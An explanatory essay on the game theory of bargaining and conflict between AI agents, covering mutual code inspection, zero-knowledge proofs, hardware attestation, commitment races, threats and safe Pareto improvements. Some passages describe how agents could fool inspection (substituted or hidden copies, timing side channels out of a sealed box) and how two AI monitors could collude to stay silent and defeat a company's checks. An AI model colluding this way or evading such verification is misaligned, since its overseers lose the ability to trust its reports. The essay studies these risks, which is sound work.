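The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The programs must bind their owners even after disclosure, when A has agreed to take 0.45 but could get 0.6 by fighting. They must also be the programs that really act, which is a separate problem. The players need a common random signal, for example to draw lots for something they can't divide, and they have to settle on one of many possible agreements. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that different agents may implement commitments in incompatible ways. DiGiovanni and Clifton largely accept this. They call their framework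 an "idealized standard" and write that neither human institutions nor AI systems have the abilities it requires.

The programs in the theorem recognise only the exact programs that the players agreed on, which was also the weakness of Tennenholtz's original program. DiGiovanni and Clifton relax this requirement by adapting Oesterheld's simulation method, so that their program discloses its information and keeps the agreement if it finds that the others would. Like Oesterheld's program, it goes ahead without a full check with a small probability ε. All the programs use a shared random signal for this, so they stop simulating together, and the chain of simulations is certain to end even with three or more players. The signal doesn't reveal how far along the chain a program is, because a program that could recognise a simulation might behave well there and cheat in the real game.

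Cheating will occasionally succeed against this program, but DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the expected gain from it is at most u(1/(1 − ε)² − 1), where u is the highest payoff in the game. With a prize of 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 0.02. With ε = 0.1 it is about 0.23, which is more than the 0.2 that peace saves, so the guarantee is not much use unless ε is small.

### Copies in a sealed box

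If A can read B's program, A can learn any private information stored there, even if B's disclosure rule would withhold it. B could keep this information in a separate module and show A only the code that governs its strategy, but this again requires an agent with separable parts.

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest another way, in which each agent puts a copy of itself into a secure box. The copies can read each other's full code but cannot act on the outside world. The copies work out what each agent's program would disclose and do, and report only that to the agents outside. If a copy tries to send out anything that the other agent's program has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. In the hidden-flaw example, A's copy would see B's strength and flaw but send out only the agreed demand of 0.45.

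A copy of an AI agent can inspect everything inside a sealed environment and then be deleted, so B risks only the information that leaves that environment. No treaty between the superpowers could have used such an inspector, because an officer who visited an air base to count bombers would go home remembering how the base was laid out.

Even a very small leak could expose a weakness, though. If B's weak point is in one of two places, A's copy could reveal which by reporting immediately for one and a second later for the other. So the box would have to fix the timing and format of every message as well as its content.

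Engineers who work on treaties between states face the same problem with whole data centres. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway on every cable that leaves a data centre. It would record a fingerprint of all the traffic, so that an auditor could later demand the original data and have them checked in a facility that keeps them private. It would also remove signals hidden in the timing of messages or in their headers. The design needs no processor that both sides trust. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

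The computing power the box needs may be a harder limit. Clifton points out that a very complex agent's willingness to fight may depend on so many things that the only way to discover it is to simulate the agent in many hypothetical situations. A box that could do this might need as much computing power as the agents themselves.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Nobody has built a sealed box for bargaining agents, but some tools can reveal an answer without the data behind it. A zero-knowledge proof does this with mathematics alone. B first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them. B then runs the model on a question and gives the answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it. In many designs, B encodes the calculation so that a single false step would cause errors almost everywhere, and the checker examines a few places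 at random. Random numbers mask the weights, so the checker learns nothing about them beyond what the answer reveals.

These proofs are still much slower than running the model, but they seem less impractical for large models than they did until recently. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, and repeats an estimate that a reply of 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) would take 18 days. That estimate is too high for a finished reply, because one pass can cover all of its tokens. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives proving times of roughly 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token for published systems. In a test reported in *zkComposer* (2026), a server took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens that it had generated in less than a tenth of a second.

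The cost of proving a model's run fell sharply in 2026. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) proved a 4,096-token run of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, for 6.4 cents. Per parameter and token, the system is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, although a proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as the run itself. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights.

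FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the model's weights. According to Solberg, it works on a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 16 billion are active for any one token. One chip processes about 111 tokens per second, in windows of 1,024 tokens. By default, each proof covers only one token of output, which is enough for a yes-or-no answer. At this rate, 10,000 yes-or-no questions that each filled a window would take one chip about 26 hours. One commitment to the weights can support at most 688,127 batches of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design whose secrecy does not degrade with use.

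These results make *Beyond Training*, a survey from September 2026, partly out of date. The survey found that none of the four vendors it examined offered such proofs, and it judged the proofs orders of magnitude too expensive for the most advanced models. A company could now afford to prove its model's answers to a list of short questions. The same may not be true of long negotiations, since the longest run that Solberg proved was 16,384 tokens.

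Proofs about training are further from practical use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving takes 130.6 seconds for a 512-token sample on a model with 13 billion parameters, plus about two minutes per billion parameters to commit to the weights. That sample is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens developers use to train large models.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing relies on hardware instead. A chip runs an agreed program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot read, releases only the result, and signs a statement identifying the program it ran. The chip runs the model directly, so nobody has to compute a proof, but both sides must trust the chip.

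Nvidia's recent AI chips have this feature. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a pilot in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. No organisation had to show its data to the others. Harack thinks others could apply the same approach at scale today.

Harack would not rely on confidential computing to protect state secrets. Companies designed it for commercial use, and he thinks it might be foolhardy to trust it against a determined effort by the United States or China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that attackers can extract secrets from a chip's sealed areas by measuring its power use or timing. It describes the technology as better suited to checks on a single chip than to certifying the training of a leading model, which takes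 thousands of chips. For the most sensitive cases, Harack suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee, where cryptographic commitments would show whether a state had brought the true records of its earlier computations. He expects a complete system of this kind to need a few more years of research.

### Auditors that forget

Proofs and sealed chips work best when the question is exact, such as whether a model scored above 90 per cent on a given test. Many questions that matter to a rival are vaguer, such as whether a set of military plans is mainly defensive. An AI auditor could read the plans inside a sealed machine, give a one-word verdict and then have its memory erased. Harack points out that the parties can inspect every byte of a program to make sure it keeps only what it needs, whereas no one can check this for a human inspector.

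Verification by AI systems is the least developed of the tools. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes it as under-explored and says that it depends on favourable developments in AI capabilities and safety. Running an AI auditor would take little computation compared with proving each step of its work, but its verdict would be only an opinion. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a particular model gave the verdict, but not that the model understood the plans or that nobody had written them to mislead it. Both sides would also have to trust the same model, and each might suspect the other of having tampered with the model's training.

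### Whether it was the right test

Each of these tools can show that someone carried out an agreed procedure, but the procedure may still measure the wrong thing. An owner who knows a test's questions in advance can train the model to pass it, so Harack argues that the inspector may need to keep its tests secret too. Sealed hardware could protect both sides' secrets, but the owner would then have to agree to a test without seeing the questions.

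The system under test may also differ from the one in use. Solberg had to convert the 32-billion-parameter model to whole-number arithmetic, and the converted version's top-ranked next token matched the original's only 86.3 per cent of the time. The proof applies to the converted version, so it provides little evidence about an owner who keeps using the original.

Answers that are harmless on their own can also expose a weakness when combined. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from 1,024, so a rival allowed unlimited questions could locate a weak point without seeing the defences. The parties therefore have to limit the number of questions and agree on which subjects the questions may cover.

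In the hidden-flaw example, even two honest sides could disagree about what to measure. B's chance of winning is 0.6 only while A does not know about the flaw, so B will want a test that ignores the flaw. A could reply that its spies might have found it. If the chance of that was one half, B's chance of winning was 0.45 and war was worth 0.35 to it, so A could have demanded 0.65 instead of 0.5. But A can make this argument only if it knows that there is a flaw, and B has a strong incentive not to raise it.

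## Which conflicts would remain if inspection were perfect

If engineers solved all of these problems, AI agents could read each other without error. Each agent would know how strong the other was and what it would do in any situation, but they could still have reasons to fight. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a 2022 series of essays by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, gives the fullest list of these reasons. It covers costly conflict, meaning an outcome that every party likes less than some other possible outcome, and conflict that at least one party doesn't find costly.

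The list starts from Fearon's causes of war. Fearon assumed that parties who could reach a good outcome would find it, but Clifton drops this assumption and adds coordination failures. The argument that the list is complete is informal, applies only to agents that maximise expected value, and sets aside a few implausible cases.

| Cause of conflict | What perfect inspection does |
|---|---|
| Private information | Removes it |
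| Inability to commit | Removes it only together with binding commitments |
| A prize that the sides cannot divide | Removes it only together with a binding promise to respect a draw |
| Both sides expect a bad outcome and act accordingly | Leaves it, though binding commitments offer a way out |
| Fear that the other side punishes cooperation | Removes it if each side reads before it chooses its policy |
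| Incompatible demands | Leaves it, even with binding commitments |
| Preferences that make conflict attractive | Leaves it |

Nobody has measured what share of conflict falls under each cause. The table therefore cannot show how much conflict inspection would prevent.

Perfect inspection would most clearly help with conflicts caused by private information. In the strong-or-weak example, A would read B's strength and ask for a share that B would accept. But even if each side could read what the other knows and plans, they might still disagree about who would win. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to a war between people and AI systems of roughly human ability. He expects disagreement about the odds, partly because such a war would have no precedent and partly because people and AIs may analyse the same evidence differently. Inspection would then show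 each side that the other's estimate was sincere, but it would not make the estimates agree. This seems a smaller problem for two similar AI agents than for an AI and a government.

### A war over shifting power

When power is shifting, two sides can go to war even if neither is hiding anything. Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. A would win a war today with probability 0.6, but B is growing stronger, so A's chance will fall to 0.1 tomorrow. If they fight, each side loses 0.1 once, and the winner keeps everything from then on. Both sides know all this, and B will make the demands tomorrow.

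A war today is worth 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1 to A and 2 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.7 to B. If A waits, a war tomorrow will be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to it, so B can take all of tomorrow's prize. The most A can get from peace is therefore 1, the whole of today's prize. B would gladly give that up, because it would get 1 tomorrow instead of 0.7 from war, but A still does better by attacking.

If B can bind itself to give A 0.6 in each period, A gets 1.2 in total and B gets 0.8, and both prefer peace. Inspection helps here only if nobody can change B's policy, because then A can read it and rely on it. If B's owner can rewrite the policy tomorrow, A learns little about what it will receive by reading it today.

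Inspection could even start this war. Suppose A thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that B will grow. If B doesn't grow, a war tomorrow will still be worth 0.5 to A, so B will have to concede that much then. A can demand 0.8 today, and B will accept even if it isn't growing, because 0.2 today and 0.5 tomorrow add up to the 0.7 it would get from war. Peace is then worth 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.15 to A on average, so A keeps the peace. A would attack if an inspection revealed that B will grow. If A had instead put the chance of growth at 50 per cent, peace would have been worth only 1.05 and A would have attacked, so an inspection that found no growth would have prevented a war.

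A smaller shift would not cause a war. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.3, a war tomorrow would be worth 0.2 to A, and peace could give it as much as 1.2. So the danger depends on how large and sudden the shift is compared with the cost of fighting. Goldstein thinks AI is especially likely to produce large, sudden shifts, because new abilities can appear abruptly as developers add data and computing power, and AI systems may improve themselves. He suggests capping increases in AI capabilities.

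Patell and Guest consider a case in which America's rivals might attack to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage through AI. If those rivals would stay calm once they knew America's true motives and capabilities, the only problem is a lack of information. But if America would be tempted to break its promises after gaining the advantage, it has to change its own incentives or make it impossible to do what its rivals fear.

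AI agents may have ways of doing this that governments lack. Clifton suggests that two agents could build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. A growing party could also promise to stop growing or to compensate the other. If the growth comes from a choice, such as building a data centre, inspectors can check whether the party has stopped, as in the deals Coe and Vaynman studied.

### Committing before the other side does

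The ability to make binding commitments creates its own danger. In the game of Chicken, two drivers, A and B, head towards each other, and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. Each pair of payoffs lists A's first.

| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| A dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| A swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If A throws its steering wheel out of the window and B sees this, B's best choice is to swerve, and A gets 5. Each driver therefore wants to be first. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that AI agents could face the same pressure. An agent that can bind itself by editing its own code gains by doing so before its rivals, and may not think the commitment through.

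He imagines two AIs that each decide to punish anyone who tries to bully them. One counts any demand above a certain fair share as bullying, and the other uses a slightly different definition of fairness. Years later they meet, read each other's commitments, and find themselves locked into a war.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni gives an example in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. If verification takes time, both may make this commitment before either finds out about the other. Perfect inspection would not help them, because they committed before they met. It also makes early commitment more attractive, since a driver in a game of chicken gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel if the other driver cannot see it.

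Each AI could instead promise to drop its demand if the other had made an incompatible one. But DiGiovanni points out that a rival that could read this promise would have a reason to make a high demand and wait for the AI to back down. Each might therefore prefer a commitment with no exceptions.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has proposed a way to resist such demands without always refusing them. Suppose two agents must divide $10 or get nothing, and one demands $6 while the other thinks $5 is fair. The second agent accepts with a probability slightly below five sixths, so the first gets slightly less than $5 on average and gains nothing by demanding more. If the first agent sincerely thinks $6 is fair, both agents lose the money only about one time in six, rather than every time. Yudkowsky acknowledges that he doesn't know how to solve the general problem.

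*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) was another attempt, but in April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author then claimed only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

It isn't clear how often AI agents would get into such races. Agents that expect others to resist bullying have less reason to try it, and careful agents may see the danger and wait. But waiting is safe only if the others also wait or cannot gain by moving first.

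### Several good settlements and no agreed way to choose

Even without a race, the two drivers may fail to agree. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each 3 on average. But if each expects to dare while the other swerves, each expects 5 and refuses the coin toss. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) add in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that a driver may claim to expect 5 whether or not it does, because the claim strengthens its bargaining position.

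Perfect inspection would expose false claims, but the parties could still sincerely disagree. The commitment folk theorem doesn't resolve such disagreements, since it shows only that many agreements are possible.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show how this can happen to programs that read each other's code. Two AI assistants must each choose one of three meeting times. The first time is worth 3 to A's owner and 1 to B's, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different times, the owners don't meet and both get 0.

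Each owner thinks the other will probably submit a program that insists on its owner's preferred meeting time but gives way to a program that never yields. The best reply is therefore a program that never yields, so both owners submit one and the meeting never happens. The programs' ability to read each other perfectly doesn't prevent this, because the owners had to choose them before either could be read.

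People often solve such problems with focal points, solutions that stand out to both sides. A river may become a border, for example, because each army expects the other to stop there. Goldstein worries that people and AIs would have few focal points for limiting a war, because AI systems might have no cities, civilians or territory. An agreement to spare each other's cities makes little sense if only one side has any. Similar AI agents might share more focal points with each other than with people.

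### Making failed bargaining less costly

Safe Pareto improvements can partly remedy these failures. A safe Pareto improvement changes how the parties bargain so that each does at least as well as it otherwise would have, no matter how they would have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea for games that people play through representatives.

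Suppose A and B have each locked in a demand for 60 per cent of a prize worth 1. As in the first bargaining example, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. They could agree in advance to settle any clash between their demands with a lottery that A wins with probability 0.6. The lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so each gains 0.1 compared with war, and neither has to lower its demand or accept the other's idea of fairness.

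A surrogate goal works in a similar way against threats. The designer makes an agent care about something harmless, such as whether anyone simulates clouds on a computer. The agent gives in to threats to simulate clouds as readily as it would to threats against its real interests. If the agent cares slightly more about the surrogate than about those interests, a threatener will target the surrogate, and carrying out the threat will do no real damage.

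Payments can help too. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that the two drivers write "dare" or "swerve" on paper instead of driving. Whatever they write, they choose an outcome worth 6 to them in total, then make payments so that each ends up with the payoff the written moves would have given. If both write "dare", each must end up with −9, or −18 in total, so together they have to give away 24.

Before playing, they sell an outsider the right to collect the 24 they give up if both write "dare". In one equilibrium of Chicken each driver dares one time in six, so both would write "dare" one time in 36. The right is therefore worth 24/36, or about 0.67, and the drivers share the price. They have the same incentives as in the real game, but they never crash, and the outsider's payment makes up for what they sometimes give away. The scheme assumes that the outsider cannot influence the game and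 that the players can always pay, but two countries could hardly hand over anything equivalent to the losses of a major war.

The lottery and similar arrangements are also hard to achieve. The parties must agree on which improvement to adopt, and A might want a lottery that it wins 65 per cent of the time. They must also bind themselves to respect the result.

Parties to a safe Pareto improvement also have to avoid bargaining harder just because the improvement makes failure less harmful. DiGiovanni describes an agent that demands 60 per cent whether or not its counterpart agrees to the improvement, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known the counterpart would refuse. If the counterpart does refuse, the higher demand makes a real conflict more likely. To rule this out, the parties may need to verify how each would have behaved in situations that never arose. Perfect inspection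 would help with this, so safe Pareto improvements are one of the better reasons to want it.

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve the problem of getting both programs to choose the same improvement. In their scheme, each program first computes what would happen if both followed their original plans. If the result is bad for both, the programs look for an alternative that both have listed as acceptable. In the meeting example, they could switch from missing each other to meeting at the third time, which is worth 1 to each owner.

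Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers a program that guarantees it at least what it would get from the efficient outcome it likes least. One important assumption is that no player expects others to punish it for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni has since written that one of the algorithms needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which encourages other players to exploit it.

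The guarantee is also limited, because it rules out only conflicts that leave at least one side worse off than if it had surrendered completely, as an all-out nuclear war might. It doesn't rule out war in the war example. The efficient outcomes there include giving the whole prize to one side, which leaves the other with 0, and war gives both sides more than that (0.5 for A and 0.3 for B).

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of improvement on random two-player games, with 50,000 games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing the players to pay each other made improvements much more common, but it also tended to make choosing between them harder, because payments can shift the gains from one player to the other. Random games may not resemble real disputes, so these results are better evidence of how the methods compare than of how often they would prevent a conflict.

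Early decisions could also make safe Pareto improvements impossible. In DiGiovanni's example, developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against the AI acquiring bad goals, but it would also prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had killed everyone who could approve the change.

### Agents that do not mind fighting

Fighting has so far been a loss to both sides, but an agent that values another's suffering may not count it as a loss. In the earlier example, A would win the war with probability 0.6. Let s be the amount each side would give up to make the other lose 1. The table shows how spite narrows the range of shares for A that both sides prefer to war.

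| s | Least that A accepts | Most that B concedes | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | A single point |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.57 | None |

When s is 1, each side gains as much from the other's losses as it suffers from its own, so the costs of war cancel out. When s is higher, both sides prefer war to any division of the prize. Inspection would reveal that preference but not change it.

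Clifton also describes unforgiving agents, which would rather punish a counterpart for ever than accept less than their preferred settlement. Clifton thinks both extremes are unlikely, but milder versions matter because they narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes every other cause of conflict more dangerous. An agent might become spiteful if its training rewarded it for beating others rather than for doing well, since it could then gain by harming them. An AI that learned from human behaviour might also pick up hostile habits that people would not endorse on reflection. The remedy for either problem is to change the training.

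### Threats that everyone can believe

Mutual inspection may also cause harm by making threats believable. Suppose A can demand 1 from B and threaten to make B lose 5 if B refuses. A would lose 1 by carrying out the threat. If B expects A to back down, B ignores the threat, and A has no reason to make it.

Now suppose A can prove that it has bound itself to carry out the threat, and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that B will pay. The threat is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 to A. B loses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 on average. One time in ten, B refuses and A carries out the threat, which leaves both worse off.

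B could protect itself by proving first that it would never pay, but that would return both sides to the commitment race. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) warns that some abilities that help agents cooperate are closely related to those that help them coerce. Clifton thinks perfect disclosure and commitment might end conflicts caused by secrecy and broken promises, while small improvements in these abilities could make such conflicts worse. Clifton says game-theoretic modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk supports the point about threats, but the essay doesn't include the model.

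### Knowing how close a rival is

Knowledge of a rival's progress can also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. Enmity runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

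If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. The formulas give the following average risks for two teams.

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, μ = 1 | Enmity 1, μ = 2 | Enmity 0.5, μ = 1 | Enmity 0.5, μ = 2 |
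|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even their own | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 33% | 56% | 19% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 42% | 23% |

In every column, the risk is lowest when teams don't know even their own capability. But teams would usually know this before inspection began, so comparing the last two rows is more useful. They show that learning about a rival can raise the risk, lower it or leave it unchanged. It lowers the risk when enmity is limited and capability doesn't matter much compared with cutting corners.

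*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model of two states, luck also matters, and a small lead may raise a state's chance of winning only slightly. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart and cut back on safety when they learn that they are close. The paper finds that public information is less dangerous than private information unless small leads are highly decisive. It also cites Einstein's remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

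This reply weakens the case for secrecy, but it doesn't show that a race to build powerful AI would be safer in the open, because nobody knows how decisive a small lead would be. Another reason for caution comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which pairs of people chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe option. This is only indirect evidence about inspection, because the experiment varied how much people stood to lose by taking risks, not what they knew about each other.

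Secrecy also has drawbacks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety research. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can prevent the trust an agreement needs. In their model, the teams learn about each other's capability, but inspectors could also examine precautions. If each team could bind itself to full safety and check that the others had done the same, no team would need to skip precautions to keep up.

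### Agents that trust each other too well

The agents' cooperation may also be bad for everyone else. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats collusion as a separate failure from miscoordination and conflict. Suppose a company has two AI agents check each other's work and rewards each for reporting the other's faults. Each has reason to report if it can't rely on the other's silence. But if they can read each other's code, each can promise to stay silent as long as the other does. The same promise let the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate, but here it defeats the company's checks.

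Sellers' agents could use the same kind of promise to keep prices high, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* warns that skill at cooperating can help a group exclude others. A company might therefore want its AI agents to be readable to its rivals' agents, but not to the agents that supervise them.

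## Proving that the inspected system is the one that acts

When Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni published their essays in 2022, a reader asked how AGIs that let each other examine copies of themselves would know the copies were genuine. One of the authors replied that this was an important question, and that people who skip over the practical difficulties can overstate the case for optimism. The author knew of no work on program games that explained how one agent could get enough evidence that it had the other's real code. The essays had assumed that AGIs might solve the problem in ways people can't foresee. But AGIs might also find unforeseen ways to deceive each other, and the author was unsure which ability would prevail.

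Even if A inspects a copy of B's agent and finds that it keeps its agreements, A could still be wrong about what will happen next. B may have handed over a substitute and kept the agent that will actually act. The inspected agent may be genuine, but B may have hidden other copies, perhaps offline until some agreed date. B may also retrain the agent or give it new instructions after the inspectors leave. The agent may also have made arrangements before the inspection, such as paying someone to attack A next month. Its code would then look harmless, because the attack no longer depends on it.

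People have proposed four main remedies, and none of them deals with all of these gaps.

| | Substituted copy | Hidden copies | Later changes | Outside arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation by hardware | Detects it, if A trusts the chip | Misses them | Detects them, if A keeps checking | Misses them |
| Inspecting the machines | Detects it on those machines | May find large computers, but not small ones | Detects them while monitoring lasts | Mostly misses them |
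| Jointly built arbitrator | Needs attestation or inspection as well | May infer them from B's history | Must judge again after each change | May infer them from B's history |
| Jointly built successor | Avoids the problem | Leaves them in place | Both sides can guard against them | Leaves them in place |

### Attestation by hardware

Attestation is evidence, usually from hardware and cryptography, that a given machine is running a given program. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the machine starts, the chip checks that its basic software carries the manufacturer's signature. It then computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded, a short string that changes if even one bit of the program changes. The chip signs the fingerprint with its key and sends it to A. A then compares it with the fingerprint of the copy A inspected. If A puts a fresh random number in each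 request, B can't reply with an old signature.

The same neural network may bargain patiently under one set of instructions and ruthlessly under another, so A needs fingerprints of the instructions and of the software that connects the network to its tools, as well as of the weights. An agent that keeps notes as it works is even harder to verify, because the notes can change its later behaviour.

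The same problem arises in treaty verification when a state submits one model for safety tests and deploys another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests checking that the code and weights in the sealed test environment match those in use. A could apply the same idea to bargaining by accepting only messages signed with a key that exists just inside the attested program. A would then reject messages from a substitute, but B could still use the substitute to act in other ways.

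Attestation can show that a chip runs the inspected program, but it can't show that B runs nothing else. It also depends on the chip's key staying secret, since anyone who extracts the key can sign a false fingerprint. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, attesting to what AI chips are doing still needs research before regulators or treaty bodies could depend on it.

Rival states also have reason to doubt the chips themselves. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies them as the weak point. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by slightly altering the chemistry of its silicon, without adding a circuit or changing the layout, and that an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change. A state may also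 fear that a foreign chip maker would obey the government of its home country. Nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

### Inspecting the machines

Cankaya's alternative puts inspectors and monitoring devices inside the data centre and lets each side rely on its own chips. Like the gateway that Cankaya and colleagues proposed, the devices record fingerprints of the traffic for later checks. A picks some of the fingerprints at random, and B must produce the matching data in a sealed room inside the data centre. There, one computer that A trusts and another that B trusts each repeat the calculation and check that it gives the recorded output. A verdict leaves the room only if the two computers agree.

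Both sides need to inspect only simple parts, such as enclosures, one-way links and fused glass fibre splitters that send the same light to both sides' equipment. B fails the check if it cannot produce the data or if the data do not match the fingerprint. If the repeated calculation gives a different output, B may have run something other than what it declared.

Random checks work well against repeated cheating because the inspector needs to catch only one violation. If 1 per cent of B's computations break the agreement, the chance that 300 random checks miss them all is 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 per cent. The size of the data centre makes almost no difference to this figure.

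This is less reassuring to A if the agent may betray it only once. If the betrayal is one computation in a million, 300 random checks have a 0.03 per cent chance of finding it. A would have to check every decision of the relevant kind before it took effect. Cankaya designed the system to examine records afterwards, which suits a training run of several months better than an attack that takes minutes.

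A failed check can also be ambiguous, because a cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory and produce a mismatch that looks like cheating. If A excuses such mismatches, B can pass off real violations as malfunctions, but if A treats every mismatch as cheating, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya compares the danger to the misjudgment of Iraq's weapons and wants the sides to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches, but does not propose a procedure.

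Under the draft's targets, the equipment would cost less than 10 per cent as much as the computers it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, and inspectors could install it in weeks or months. Cankaya published the design partly so that other specialists could find its mistakes.

### A judge that every side helps to build

A genuine copy is useful only to someone who can understand it. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay from December 2020, suggests that AI systems too complex to understand one another might pool their resources to build a much more capable arbitrator, whose only task would be to judge whether each of them will keep its promises. If several agents of similar ability built it, each could be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased it. The arbitrator would not have to punish anyone, so agents that disagreed about what the law should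 be might still accept it.

The essay leaves open how much more capable the arbitrator would have to be. Nobody can predict what a salamander will do next from a snapshot of its brain, and after years of effort biologists still cannot explain most of what a worm with 302 neurons does. A reader objected to the worm comparison because biologists have a map of the worm's connections but may not know their strengths. An AI agent's weights contain all the strengths, so an arbitrator could at least run the agent and watch what it does.

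According to the essay, the arbitrator would probably also have to study each agent's origins, history and small inconsistencies in behaviour. Studying these gives the arbitrator some chance of discovering outside arrangements. If B's agent has paid for an attack, the evidence may be in a bank's records even when the weights contain no trace of it. But the arbitrator would still need attestation or physical inspection to know that it was examining the agent that acts.

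The arbitrator would also use a lot of resources. It would have to grow as the agents became more capable, and they would support it only while their agreements were worth more than the resources it used. The essay suggests that this burden might be temporary, if agents make most of their valuable agreements early and then need the arbitrator less.

The effort needed for proof could even be useful, because it may make threats harder to prove than promises. In the earlier example, threatening B became profitable for A once A could prove it would follow through. But if the proof requires a long examination in which B must take part, B can refuse. Simple automatic devices are an exception, since A can show B how one works without B's help. Such devices are better suited to threats than to complicated trade agreements.

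### Building a successor together

Two agents could also avoid having to prove what each of them is by replacing themselves with a new agent. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) suggested this in *trade or merge?*, a message to an online mailing list. He compared two AIs with two companies that can either trade or merge. Merging saves the companies the cost of bargaining and enforcing contracts, but a larger company has more trouble making its managers and staff serve its owners. Two AIs could avoid that problem by building a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals and giving it all their information and assets. Each would need to verify only that the new AI had the agreed goals, and could do so while it was being built. Dai thought this much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

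Building a new system together is easier than verifying B's existing agent, because A didn't see that agent's past and would have to rule out every way B might have altered the program or the machine. With a new system, both sides can read the program, test the parts and watch each other assemble them. It then no longer matters what B's old agent is like, as long as it no longer has the power to act.

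The entry *value handshakes* on LessWrong illustrates the idea with an example from the writer Scott Alexander. One AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and another wants to turn it into thumbtacks. Both know that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They rewrite themselves as a single AI that makes both products in a 60–40 mix. This is better than dividing the universe, because the merged AI can use each resource for the product it suits best and can defend itself as a single agent against any third party.

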